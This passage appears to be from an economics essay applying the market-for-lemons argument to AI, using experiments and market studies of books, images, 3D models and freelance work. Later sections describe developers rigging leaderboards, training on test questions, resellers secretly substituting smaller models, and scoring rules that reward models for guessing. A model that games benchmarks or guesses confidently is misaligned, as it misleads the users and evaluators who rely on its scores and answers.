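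A good system was right 90% of the time, so using one earned 27 coins on average. A lemon was right 15% of the time, so using one earned 4.5. The researchers assumed, based on earlier studies, that a person deciding alone would be right 55% of the time and earn 16.5.

Each participant faced pools of 10 systems, of which 3, 6 or 9 were lemons, but wasn't told how many. One group saw only the systems' names. Another also saw an accuracy score for each system. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the lemons. These lemons represented systems that do well on tests but badly in real use. A third group of 30 people, who always faced 9 lemons, saw a second score as well and could identify the one good system with certainty.

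With 6 lemons in 10, a participant who picked a system at random would expect to earn:

0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 13.5 coins

That is 3 coins less than deciding alone. The break-even share of lemons, *s*, is where 27 − 22.5*s* = 16.5, or about 47%.

The accuracy score makes using a system worthwhile. Of the ten systems, the four good ones and two of the lemons have high scores, so a participant who picks among those six expects (4 × 27 + 2 × 4.5) ÷ 6 = 19.5 coins, 3 more than from deciding alone. By the same arithmetic, the score raises the break-even share of lemons from 47% to about 72%, even though it gives high scores to a third of them.

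Participants delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted far too little. Across the groups that saw only names and those that saw accuracy scores, they delegated 60% of decisions with 3 lemons, 48% with 6 and 33% with 9. A typical participant would have earned most by always delegating with 3 lemons and never delegating with 9. Participants overestimated how common lemons were when there were 3 and underestimated it when there were 6 or 9, and their estimates barely improved over the 30 decisions.

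This is a poor result, given that the conditions were good for learning. Feedback was immediate, and a lemon that is wrong on 85% of yes-or-no questions does far worse than a coin toss.

People who saw the accuracy scores delegated about as often as those who didn't, but they chose better systems. They earned about 36 more coins per ten decisions with 3 lemons and 24 more with 6. With 9 lemons they earned 8 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Erlei and colleagues write that the scores were strong enough to offset a doubling of lemons, but the effect appears smaller in their regression. Without scores, participants earned about 39 fewer coins per ten decisions with 6 lemons than with 3, and the scores recovered about 25 of those coins.

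Participants with full information delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could see which system was 90% accurate. This cost them 147 coins on average, the equivalent of about five right answers. Erlei and colleagues suggest that they may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control or distrusted AI regardless of its scores, but the experiment can't show which of these reasons applied. Even a company with an excellent, fully documented system should expect some customers to prefer their own judgement.

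### What happens when sellers can respond

The experiment used simulated sellers and fixed prices, and no seller could enter, leave or change its quality. It therefore tested how buyers behave in a market with lemons, but not whether good sellers leave.

The same payoffs show how good providers might be driven out. Suppose that delegating a decision carried a fee, and that the provider of a good system needed 4 coins per decision to cover its costs. With 2 lemons in 10, a well-informed buyer would expect to gain 6 coins by delegating and would be willing to pay the 4. With 4 lemons in 10, the buyer would expect to gain only 1.5 coins and would not pay 4, so the good providers would leave. Good providers can therefore disappear well before lemons reach 47%, the share at which delegating, even without a fee, is no better than deciding alone.

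The participants' mistaken beliefs would also affect which providers stay in the market. Buyers who overestimate how common lemons are will offer too little, and could drive good providers out of a market that has few lemons. If buyers underestimate the number of lemons, they will keep paying even in a market full of them, which helps any good providers who remain but also gives the lemons a reason to stay.

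In older experiments, people played the sellers. Students in Holt and Sherman's *Classroom Games* (1999) chose both a price and a quality grade. The market quickly reached efficient prices and grades when buyers could see the grades, but prices and grades both fell to inefficiently low levels when buyers could see only the prices. In Holt and Sherman's earlier *Advertising and Product Quality in Posted-Offer Experiments* (1990), lemons outcomes occurred in half of the markets where sellers could advertise their price but not their quality.

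Buyers may not be able to solve the problem just by remembering who sold them what. *The Robustness of Lemons in Experimental Markets* (2022) repeated a classic set of experiments with fixed identifiers for the sellers, and found that these identifiers alone were not enough to make the market efficient.

None of these older experiments involved AI. The classroom sellers also chose what quality to offer, while Akerlof's car owners could not change the quality of their cars. The results therefore apply as much to sellers cutting quality, discussed two sections later, as to good sellers leaving.

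### Work that costs almost nothing to make

In *AI-generated lemons*, Howell and Potgieter (2023) were early to apply Akerlof's argument to AI text. They looked at scientific journals and social media, where the worry was that a mass of very cheap, low-quality text would crowd out better writing. They expected human work to be easier to identify from a credible signal of who created it than from the text itself. Such a signal would not show how good the text was.

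AI output also differs from used cars in two relevant ways. The owner of a good car can keep driving it if buyers offer too little. Someone who generates a book in an afternoon has spent almost nothing, so even a tiny price covers the cost, and falling prices will hardly ever drive that seller out. The number of used cars is also roughly fixed, while one person with an LLM can add a hundred books to a shop.

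Akerlof's argument still applies to sellers who pay for something that buyers can't see. Take two herb guides, both written by an LLM. One publisher pays a botanist $2,000 to check the text and photos, and the other pays nobody. The guides look equally good in the shop, so each sells 500 copies and earns its publisher $3 a copy, or $1,500. The publisher of the checked guide loses $500 and probably won't commission another. Generating the text cost almost nothing in both cases, but that didn't make checking it any cheaper. If AI could do the checking as well as the botanist for a few dollars, much of this problem would disappear.

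The argument applies more directly to resellers of models than to the large AI developers. Every answer costs a reseller money to produce, so an honest reseller can't match the price of one that secretly substitutes a small model. The argument is weaker for the large developers because they sell under their own names, outsiders test their models constantly, and customers can pay more for a model with a better record.

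### Good sellers leaving and cheap sellers flooding in

Good work can also become harder to find even if no good seller leaves. Suppose a shop has 100 good books and 25 poor ones, and a reader needs ten minutes with a sample to tell which is which. A reader who samples books at random will find a good one after about 12 minutes on average. If 375 more poor books arrive, the average rises to 50 minutes. All 100 good books are still on sale, and readers can still recognise them, but many will give up before they find one.

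Flooding of this kind does damage through the time readers spend searching. It doesn't depend on hidden quality in Akerlof's sense, since readers discover the quality before they pay. It can still drive authors out of the market, because those whom nobody finds will eventually stop writing.

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) model a marketplace with fixed prices, where buyers search at random and buy something if it is good enough. AI work that is slightly worse than human work on average can still attract customers, because it adds variety. If it is much worse, searching stops being worthwhile, buyers leave and the market shrinks. They call only this last case a "market for lemons" effect. AI work that is just as good as human work can also drive out all the human sellers, simply because it is cheaper to make. So the departure of human artists does not by itself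 show that buyers are being sold bad work.

Other models reach similar conclusions about search. The University of Florida's *"AI slop" hurts consumers and creators* (2026) summarises one by Tianxin Zou, Zijun Shi and Yue Wu, in which middling AI content harms both consumers and professionals by making good work harder to find, though both groups can benefit as AI improves further. Zou argues that clear labels would solve the problem because consumers could go straight to the professionals' work, but this holds only as long as that work is better.

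Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, write the cost of flooding into an equation. A buyer's benefit from a work is:

*U* = *θq* − *p* − *β* ln(1 + *ηD*)

Here *q* is the work's quality, *θ* is how much the buyer cares about quality, and *p* is the price. *D* is the volume of AI work on the market, and *β* and *η* set how much that volume bothers buyers. Because of the logarithm, once there is a lot of AI work, each doubling makes buyers worse off by about the same amount. If *β* is large enough, cheaper AI makes society worse off, even though prices fall. Buyers who care most about quality may stop buying, because the extra searching outweighs what they gain from good human work.

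Nobody has measured *β*, so the model shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is. The equation also gives every buyer the same search cost, even a reader who goes straight to a favourite author's next book. Zhang and Zhang's simulation has a similar weakness. They chose its settings so that some of its 50 human creators would survive and others would not, which makes the survival of some an assumption rather than a prediction.

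Pixiv, a website for sharing anime and manga-style art, provides some evidence of lost attention. Kim, Jin and Lee, in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied posts there before and after the launch of a major AI image generator in October 2022. After the launch, creators posted less and got less attention from viewers. Uploads fell most among illustrators of the characters and franchises, such as Pokémon, with the most new AI pictures. Illustrators highly exposed to AI began to avoid the tags common on AI pictures and drew a wider range of subjects.

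Viewers on Pixiv can see a picture before deciding whether they like it, so hidden quality is an unlikely explanation. The human artists' work may have become hard to find among the AI pictures, or viewers may have liked some AI pictures as much as theirs. Moving to less crowded tags would help an artist in either case. The study measured posts and attention, not sales.

Prices can also be a poor guide to what is happening. Akerlof's spiral works through falling prices, but the stock-image platform that Goldberg and Lam studied charges the same for every image, and an AI subscription may cost the same before and after quality drops. Disappointed customers in these markets can't offer less, so they buy less often or cancel, and a good seller could lose half its income without any change in price.

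## What happened in markets for books, images, 3D models and freelance work

If Akerlof's argument fully applied to a market that cheap AI work had entered, average quality would fall, buyers would pay less and good sellers would leave. Researchers have looked for these effects in markets for images, 3D models, books and freelance work. Which sellers leave matters as much as how many, because the best leave first in Akerlof's market, while in ordinary competition a better or cheaper rival usually drives out the weakest.

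The markets also differ in whether they label AI-generated work. Labels let buyers form separate expectations of AI and human work, so bad AI pictures needn't lower what buyers will pay a photographer. When AI novels aren't labelled, bad ones can make readers less willing to try any novelist they don't already know.

### Labelled images

The best before-and-after evidence comes from a stock-image platform studied by Goldberg and Lam, which sells pictures by subscription to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 the platform began to accept AI images if artists labelled them. It didn't allow AI images of real brands because of copyright concerns, so the researchers used searches for brand names as a comparison group. If the pictures on sale under "tennis ball" changed after December 2022 and those under "Starbucks" didn't, AI is the likely reason. They compared 1,841 search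 terms, 395 of them brand names.

The labels are probably reliable. The platform screens for AI images, and an artist caught lying loses their account and all their pictures. Artists also have little to gain from lying, since every picture costs the same.

Kellogg School of Management's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026) summarises newer estimates that Goldberg presented in May 2026. Production of images rose by 136% and total sales by 82%, but human artists' output fell by 15%, their sales by 28%, and the number of them active on the platform by 29%. The 2025 version of the study had put the rise in total sales at 39%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

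Many human sellers therefore left, and they seem to have been the weaker artists, whereas Akerlof's argument predicts that the better ones would leave. To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a program on pictures from before the change to predict from a picture's appearance whether it would sell. By this measure, quality rose by 10% across all images and by 2% among those made by humans.

The quality measure is rough. Given one picture that sold and one that didn't, the program would pick the one that sold about 72% of the time. It was also trained on pictures made before AI images were allowed, so it gives AI pictures higher scores when they resemble what used to sell. It may not give a lower score to a hand with six fingers, because few of the older pictures would have had one.

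Image production grew faster than sales, so the average new image became less likely to sell. The sales rate of human images fell by only 5%. Stanford's business school, where Goldberg works, describes buyers as choosing AI images over human ones. Many did, but buyers seem to have passed over even more AI images than they bought.

The evidence on variety has also become less favourable to AI. The 2025 version reported that variety rose by 28% to 35%. The 2026 summary stresses that AI images are closely clustered, which may limit their value to the market, and that human artists have moved into niches.

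This platform charges the same for every image, so its data can't show whether buyers would pay less. The study also can't show how much the labels helped, because the platform required them from the day it allowed AI images. The platform reviews every submission by hand and rejects poor or repetitive pictures, which could have kept quality up even without labels.

### Labelled art on Pixiv

Pixiv also tells viewers which pictures are AI-generated, based on creators' declarations and its own detection software. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* compares illustrators there with comic artists, who faced less competition from AI. A comic needs a character to look the same in every panel, and the image generators of 2022 were bad at that. Just after the generator NovelAI launched in October 2022, about 22% of new illustrations were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics.

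Established illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts after the launch, relative to the comic artists. The drop was 14.3% for those with the most income at stake, who mostly linked their posts to sites where they sold work or subscriptions, and 9.4% for the rest. The most prolific 1% also cut back disproportionately, but prolific artists aren't necessarily good ones, so this doesn't show that the best artists left.

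The label did not prevent any of this, perhaps because viewers liked much of the AI work. Among posts by established creators, AI illustrations averaged 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, and human illustrations averaged 75. The newcomers who used AI also posted about 15 times a month, compared with fewer than two for established illustrators, so a viewer who is happy with either kind of picture will see many more made with AI.

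### 3D models

AI work has sold much worse on CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models used in games, visual effects and 3D printing. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), which covers June 2025 to May 2026, roughly one in six of the models uploaded were AI-made, but these brought in about one dollar in 90. CGTrader can evidently tell which models are AI-made, but its post doesn't say whether buyers can.

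The real gap in earnings between AI models and the average model may be much smaller than the fifteenfold difference those two fractions imply. If "uploads" means new models, AI's share of the whole catalogue is well below one in six, while the revenue comes from both old and new models. CGTrader's supply grew by 18.5% over the year, so new models would make up about 16% of the catalogue, and new AI models about 2.6%. With 1.1% of revenue, AI models would then earn a little over 40% as much as the average model, which is still poor. New models have also had less time to sell.

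Prices on CGTrader fell by an average of 9.7%, which the company attributes to supply growing by 18.5% and demand by only 5.1%. If the demand figure refers to units sold and the price figure to prices paid, total revenue fell by about 5%. Prices fell most for the lowest-rated models, while top-rated ones kept 65.4% of revenue from computer-graphics models, about the same share as before. This doesn't look like Akerlof's spiral, because buyers who couldn't tell good models from bad would have cut what they paid for both.

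CGTrader is reporting on its own market and has a commercial interest in this result, because a customer who could generate a good model with AI would have less need of a marketplace. In the post, CGTrader thanks its designers, tells them that human work won, and recommends its subscription to buyers.

There are several possible reasons why AI did so much better on the image platform, and no available data show how much each one matters. A buyer can judge a stock photo by looking at it, but a 3D model can look fine on the screen and then fail in the printer. CGTrader reports the most caution among buyers of models for printing. The image platform also removes weak pictures before buyers see them. Image generators may have been better than 3D generators, since the most common complaint among CGTrader's surveyed buyers who had tried AI generation was that the output wasn't good enough. Part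 of the difference comes from measurement, because Goldberg and Lam counted images sold while CGTrader counted dollars, which makes cheap models look less successful.

### Unlabelled books on Amazon

Amazon requires authors to tell it when AI generated their text, images or translations, but not when AI only assisted them. It doesn't pass this information on to readers.

*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) is the largest study of these books. Monthly ebook releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, and more than half of the books released in 2025 contained AI text. Average usage and star ratings fell, mainly because the share of AI books grew. Authors who were active before LLMs increased their total output, while their output without AI held steady.

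An earlier version from May 2026, titled *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, gives the details. Reimers and Waldfogel drew a random sample of 331,360 ebooks released between 2020 and 2025, and ran Pangram's detector on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of them. Human books averaged 81.9 customer ratings and AI books averaged 5.9, but many of the human books came out earlier and had longer to collect ratings. After adjusting for age, subject and month of release, the researchers estimated that an AI book would have about 61% fewer ratings than a human book six years after release.

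Most of the gap exists because authors whose earlier books had attracted few readers were more likely to use AI than successful authors were. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the gap shrank to between 35% and 40% of its original size. The gap also narrowed from 2023 to 2025, apparently because the LLMs improved.

The average new book can get worse without readers ending up with worse books. Within each category and month, the 200 most-used new books were about as popular as before, and those ranked below 200 were more popular than books at the same ranks used to be. With three times as many releases, there are more moderately successful books. Amazon's readers can make use of this extra choice because they have reviews, samples and sales ranks to guide them, whereas Akerlof's buyers could not, since every car looks the same to them.

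### What ratings and stars can measure

Reimers and Waldfogel's main measure is the number of ratings, which closely tracked sales in a separate set of Amazon ebooks. The May version defines quality as "whatever induces people to buy books". This makes sense for studying demand, but it doesn't measure how well a book serves its reader. Two herb guides that look the same to shoppers count as equally good even if only one has the right photos, and an excellent guide that nobody advertises counts as bad. The latest version replaces "Quality" in the title with "Usage", which is the more accurate word.

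Star ratings better reflect what readers thought. After adjusting for subject and month, AI books scored about 0.2 stars lower. But the ratings come only from people who chose a book and rated it, and a book with no ratings has no score. Suspicion of AI may also lower some scores, since Dibia found reviewers accusing books of AI authorship on little evidence. Errors that readers didn't notice wouldn't affect their ratings.

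Both measures therefore best detect faults that readers can see, while Akerlof's argument is about hidden faults. The fall in average ratings shows that many AI books were unpopular or disappointing, but not how many satisfied readers bought a book full of mistakes.

### Are readers better off?

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated how much the new books benefited readers, measured by consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. Their estimate shrank as they revised the paper. The January 2026 version estimated that LLMs could eventually raise the surplus from books by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) put the gain at about 5%, or 10% at the peak rate of releases. The May version gave 7.2% for books released in 2025, with a range of 3.2% to 9.8% depending on how readily readers switch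 between books. The latest version describes the gain only as modest.

The May estimate compares all the year's new books with only those written by humans. Its model assumes that readers can ignore bad books without being harmed by them, so extra books can never make readers worse off. The estimate can therefore show the size of a gain, but it can't show a loss. In a second calculation, which can show a loss, NBER's summary reports that surplus would have fallen by 13% if the same number of books had come out as before LLMs, but at the new, lower average quality.

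In the model by Zou, Shi and Wu, middling AI content is harmful because of the time readers spend searching. The model allows for a better outcome as AI improves, and the narrowing gap between AI and human books is a reason to hope for it. But there were also far more of the 2025 books than of the 2023 ones, and neither study measures how much longer readers now search.

### Novels with and without AI text

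Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied what happened to books that competed with AI-generated ones. They randomly sampled 14,419 self-published novels released between January 2023 and March 2026, ran an AI-text detector on the full text of each, and matched the novels to daily Amazon sales. None of the novels came with a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

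Novels with more than a quarter of their text flagged as AI made up 20% of the sample, but only 12.1% of copies sold and 11.3% of revenue around their launch. Even so, their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by the second quarter of 2026, and the most successful one earned $643,000 from 80,431 copies in its first year.

The paper's headline result is that 19.2 times as many novels had sales in the first quarter of 2026 as in the first quarter of 2023, but revenue was only 8.9 times as high, so revenue per selling novel fell by more than half. Revenue per novel would probably have fallen in this sample even if nobody had used AI, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023 and most books sell best when they come out. The sample began with a few titles, all new, but by 2026 most of its novels were one to three years old.

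Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, using only revenue from each book's pre-orders and first 90 days on sale. Revenue per novel was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres. Among novels with no AI text, it fell in seven of eight, so poorly selling AI books can't fully explain the decline. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per human novel rose by 35%. AI reached that genre latest and least, which the researchers take as evidence that AI caused the losses elsewhere.

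They may be right, but one exception among eight genres is weak evidence, and fantasy could just have been in fashion. Revenue per novel also rose in 2024, when AI was already spreading, and then fell in 2025. The researchers present their comparisons only as associations. One of the five largest publishers supplied the sales data, and publishers have an interest in the copyright cases the researchers hope to inform. However, the researchers chose the novels without knowing which contained AI text.

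The average price of a copy rose by about 22%, as quarterly sales grew 7.3-fold in copies and 8.9-fold in revenue, though launch discounts on the early books could explain some of that rise. Around launch, the AI-heavy novels earned only about 8% less per copy than those without AI text. Readers who knew which novels were AI-heavy might have wanted a bigger discount.

Human authors' earnings per book fell, but neither study of Amazon shows that they quit. In the eight subcategories where Reimers and Waldfogel tracked every release, authors who had started before LLMs published more from 2024 onwards. Authors who earn less from each book may write more of them, though some may still quit later if their earnings keep falling.

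### Job applications that no longer show ability

Clients hire freelancers before the work exists, so they have to judge the worker. On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short jobs such as building a website, workers apply with a written proposal and a price. Tuck School of Business's *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes the economist Anaïs Galdin as saying that employers get around 60 applications within a few minutes.

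A proposal tailored to the job used to help buyers identify capable freelancers, because tailoring took effort and capable freelancers found that effort more worthwhile. Economists call this a signal, and it works only as long as weak candidates find it not worth the effort to copy. An LLM lets anyone write a tailored proposal in seconds.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured this for coding jobs. They had an LLM score how well each proposal matched the job, and used click data to see how long the worker had spent on it. Before LLMs, a proposal tailored one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting their bid by $26, a substantial advantage when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who put more effort into a proposal also tended to tailor it better, and were more likely to complete the job.

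After LLMs spread, employers became much less willing to pay extra for workers who tailored their proposals to the job. A well-tailored proposal also no longer predicted that a hired worker would finish the job. In April 2023 the site introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals. Among proposals written with the tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort. These findings all come from observed behaviour on the site.

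The paper's best-known numbers come from a simulation. Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market, fitted it to data from before LLMs, and then removed all written proposals. In the simulated market, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Workers lost about 4% of their surplus, but employers gained less than 1% because lower wages made up for weaker hires.

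The simulated mechanism is close to Akerlof's. Able workers tend to have higher costs, so when employers can't recognise them, less able workers undercut them. Ratings and other profile information hardly help, since they explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. But the model holds everything else about the market fixed, so employers can't respond by setting a short test or a trial task, and it leaves out any improvement that LLMs make to the freelancers' work. Nobody has observed the 19% fall on the real site.

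Other studies also find that applications have become less informative, but they differ on who benefits. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and found that access to the AI writing tool made callbacks more likely. Weaker writers' letters improved most. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that LLMs improved cover letters but did not lead to more interview invitations, because the improvements were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using LLMs placed more value on good letters written by people. Telling recruiters about LLM use could therefore restore some of the letters' value as a signal, provided that recruiters can tell which ones people wrote.

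On Upwork, another large freelance marketplace, employers seem to have relied less on education, work history and past ratings after ChatGPT's release, even though these are harder to produce with an LLM. Siddiq and Zhang (2026) analysed 2.26 million contracts from 2021 to early 2026 in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*. After the release, everything in a worker's profile except price became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired in the job categories most exposed to AI, relative to unexposed ones. Price became about 1.1% more useful, and demand moved towards cheaper workers.

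Siddiq and Zhang think clients now expect AI to make everybody's work more alike, and so see less reason to pay for experience. If clients are right, hiring the cheapest worker is sensible. If AI has only made workers look alike, clients are hiring worse workers without knowing it. The hiring data would look much the same in either case. The study also relies on profiles as they stood in March 2026, some of which workers may have rewritten since the earlier contracts. To settle the question, researchers would need independent grades of the finished work, which none of these studies has.

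### Which predictions held

None of these markets clearly shows all three effects.

| Market | Did average quality fall? | Did buyers pay less? | Did good sellers leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images, labelled | No, it rose on a rough measure | Not testable, because prices are fixed | Many human artists left, but apparently the weaker ones |
| Pixiv, labelled | Not measured | Not measured | Illustrators posted less, especially the most prolific |
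| 3D models, labelling unclear | Not measured | Yes, 9.7% less on average | No sign of it, since top-rated models kept their share of revenue |
| Amazon books, unlabelled | Yes, by usage and stars | No sign of it in the sample of novels | Established authors released more books, though human novels earned less each |
| Freelance work | Only in the simulation | Demand moved to cheaper workers on Upwork, and wages fell in the simulation | Employers hired the ablest less often, but only in the simulation |

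The results for images and books fit flooding and ordinary competition better than Akerlof's spiral. Buyers in those markets can look at a picture, read a sample or check the reviews, which is enough to keep some demand for good work. Freelance coding comes closest to Akerlof's market because the client has to choose before there is any work to inspect.

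## When cutting reliability pays for the seller

A freelancer who has won a job can still test the code less, and an AI company can use less computing power for each answer. Both are forms of moral hazard that save money immediately but risk future business, because buyers who find out may not come back. Whether a cut pays depends mainly on how much the seller earns from returning buyers and how likely those buyers are to notice.

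### The price that keeps quality up

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked what would keep a seller honest if no court enforced the promise and the seller cared only about money. They argued that the price has to be above the cost of good work, so that the seller has profit to lose. If the price only just covered that cost, the seller would cut quality even if every buyer heard about it immediately and never returned, because those buyers brought in no profit. Klein and Leffler credit Adam Smith with an early version of the idea. Smith thought that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with gold.

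*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) works out how far above cost the price must be to keep a seller from cutting quality. In a simple version with two levels of quality, the seller charges *p* each period, and good work costs the seller c_H while poor work costs c_L. A dollar next period is worth δ dollars to the seller today. If the seller does poor work, buyers notice with probability *d* each period, and then leave for good.

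A cut saves c_H − c_L now. With probability *d*, it also costs the seller all the later profit from those buyers. That profit would have been *p* − c_H every period, which is worth (*p* − c_H) × δ/(1 − δ) today. Good work therefore pays if:

*d* × (*p* − c_H) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ c_H − c_L

Rearranging gives the margin the seller needs:

*p* − c_H ≥ (c_H − c_L)(1 − δ)/(δ*d*)

Suppose good work costs 6, poor work costs 2 and δ is 0.9. Switching to poor work then saves the seller 4 but risks future profit worth nine times the margin.

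| How often buyers notice a cut | Margin needed | Lowest price that keeps quality up |
|---|---|---|
| Every time | 0.44 | 6.44 |
| One time in four | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| One time in ten | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| One time in 50 | 22 | 28 |

When buyers notice a drop in quality only one time in ten, a seller who cuts quality keeps them the other nine times. The future profit at stake must then be ten times as large to outweigh the same saving as it would if they always noticed. If good work is worth only 20 to buyers and they notice one time in 50, the seller does better by cutting quality at any price they would accept. Buyers who understand this will pay only what poor work is worth.

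A newcomer can't easily undercut these prices. In Shapiro's model, a seller without a reputation has to start at the price of poor work, which is 2 here, so it loses 4 in the first period if it does good work. If buyers always notice quality, the seller then earns 0.44 in every later period. Those earnings are worth exactly 4 at the start, so they only repay the cost of building the reputation.

The seller's patience matters as much as detection. If buyers detect a drop in quality one time in ten, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 reduces the margin needed from 4.4 to 0.40. With monthly periods, ordinary interest rates would put δ near 0.99, while 0.9 suits a seller who expects to lose about a tenth of its business each month whatever it does. AI companies may be somewhere in between. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading model on OpenRouter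 usually stayed in the lead for only a few months. However, new models in Anthropic's Sonnet family took usage mainly from older Sonnet models, so a company can keep a customer who drops one of its models.

### What the calculation assumes

The condition depends on several simplifications:

- All buyers learn about a cut together and all of them leave. Klein and Leffler note that the margin has to be higher if buyers share information less well, or if new buyers who know nothing keep arriving.
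- The seller can't start again under a new name. This may not hold for the unofficial resellers of AI models, most of which had no clearly identified owner.
- Every buyer gets the same quality.
- Buyers never blame a seller who did good work.
- Apart from losing buyers, a cut has no consequences for the seller, such as a lawsuit or a bad conscience.

False accusations can greatly increase the margin needed to deter a seller from cutting quality. Suppose buyers notice a real cut one time in ten, but also leave an honest seller one time in twenty because they wrongly think quality has dropped. The margin needed rises from 4.4 to about 12.9, because good work protects the seller less and future business is worth less when some of it will disappear anyway. The unfounded complaints that any AI service attracts could therefore weaken its incentive to maintain quality.

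### Wide margins and thin ones

Large developers seem to have a lot to lose if customers notice a drop in quality. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion and that serving customers' requests cost $2.4 billion, about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. Suppose the company could secretly halve that cost by giving worse answers. With δ at 0.9, good work would still be more profitable as long as customers noticed the worse answers at least about 1% of the time. They would have to notice about 3% of the time if the margin also had to cover the $9.7 billion Anthropic spent on computing for research and future models.

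Anthropic warns investors that it may have to lower its prices. If those prices fell by 80% and the cost of serving customers stayed the same, the 1% would rise to 16%.

These figures probably understate the temptation to cut reliability when computing power is short, because the freed chips can serve other paying customers. In April, Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown* (2026) reported that surging demand was straining Anthropic's capacity. The calculation also assumes that every customer leaves, though some would stay.

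Companies that host openly published models probably have much thinner margins. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts in early 2025 and 90 by the end of the year, with more than 20 competing to serve some models. The theory predicts that such hosts have more reason to cut reliability. The audit by Fang and colleagues fits this, since it mostly flagged the cheaper offers of Claude Opus 4.6. But nobody has compared audit results with what the hosts earn.

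### Speed, scores and rare errors

Buyers notice a decline in some qualities of an AI service much sooner than in others. In the example, if each cut saved 4, a seller with a margin of 2 would maintain any quality whose decline buyers notice at least 22% of the time and cut the others.

Users soon notice if answers take six seconds instead of two. A rise in serious errors from one in 10,000 answers to two in 10,000 is much harder to detect. Even a customer who recognises every error would need about 235,000 answers from before the change, and as many from after it, to confirm the rise by the standard used earlier for Claude Code. At 100 requests a day, collecting each set would take more than six years.

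Rewarding the qualities that are easy to measure can make the others worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of factory workers responsible for both the number of items and their quality. If the employer can count the items but can't easily judge them, paying per item may lead workers to make more items of lower quality. Critics of paying teachers by test scores feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity and writing. When two tasks compete for the same person's time, a bigger reward for one takes effort away from the other, so a fixed wage can work better than a bonus.

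For AI developers, the reward for ranking high on leaderboards is sales. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) notes that a model's leaderboard rank correlates with commercial adoption. An engineer who spends the month on competition mathematics has less time to work on rare mistakes in invoices. But the conflict is weaker for AI than for teachers, because one improvement in a model's reasoning can help with both.

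A benchmark's scoring rule can reward behaviour that buyers don't want. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that accuracy scores encourage unwarranted guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a model that is 30% sure will average 0.3 points by guessing and get nothing for admitting it doesn't know. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would average −0.4. A pharmacist using the model would prefer the second rule. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) examined ten influential evaluations and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

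### What leaderboards do to developers

Developers put effort into raising their leaderboard scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and chance moved each score by about 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. The study also found that training on even a limited amount of extra Arena data could raise a model's score by up to 112% on a test drawn from similar questions. It concluded that developers were fitting their models to the Arena at the expense of general quality.

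*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracked Arena ratings in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. Developers' later releases improved more in categories where they had been further behind the best rival, by 4.8 points for each additional 10 points they trailed. This pattern held for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study.

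Raman and colleagues say this doesn't establish that leaderboards cause the improvement. A developer whose model writes poor code has good reason to fix it even without a published ranking. Leaderboards measure all eight categories, so the study can't show whether developers neglected anything else. To test Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction, researchers would need to find a quality that leaderboards ignore and check whether it got worse as the scores rose.

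Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapted Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to benchmarks. In the simplest case, the best weight for a test question is:

*v* = *wx*/(*x* + *rs*)

Here *w* is how much society values the ability, *x* is how easily a developer can improve it, *s* is how noisy the score is, and *r* is how much the developer dislikes risk. If *rs* equals *x*, the question should get only half the weight it would get based on *w* alone. A test of rare errors is usually noisy, so even a well-designed benchmark might reward developers only weakly for preventing them.

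Haupt and colleagues also compared a widely used set of test questions with the preferences of 1,500 workers. The questions rarely involved the kinds of work these workers wanted AI to do or help with. This suggests the tests could lead developers to focus on the wrong tasks, but the researchers did not observe how developers responded.

A developer can also train directly on the test questions. *Gaperon* (2025) models this as a game in which developers gain in the rankings only if they do it more than their rivals, while the downsides include weaker general abilities and the risk of detection. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how often developers do this.

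### Customers who can check and leave

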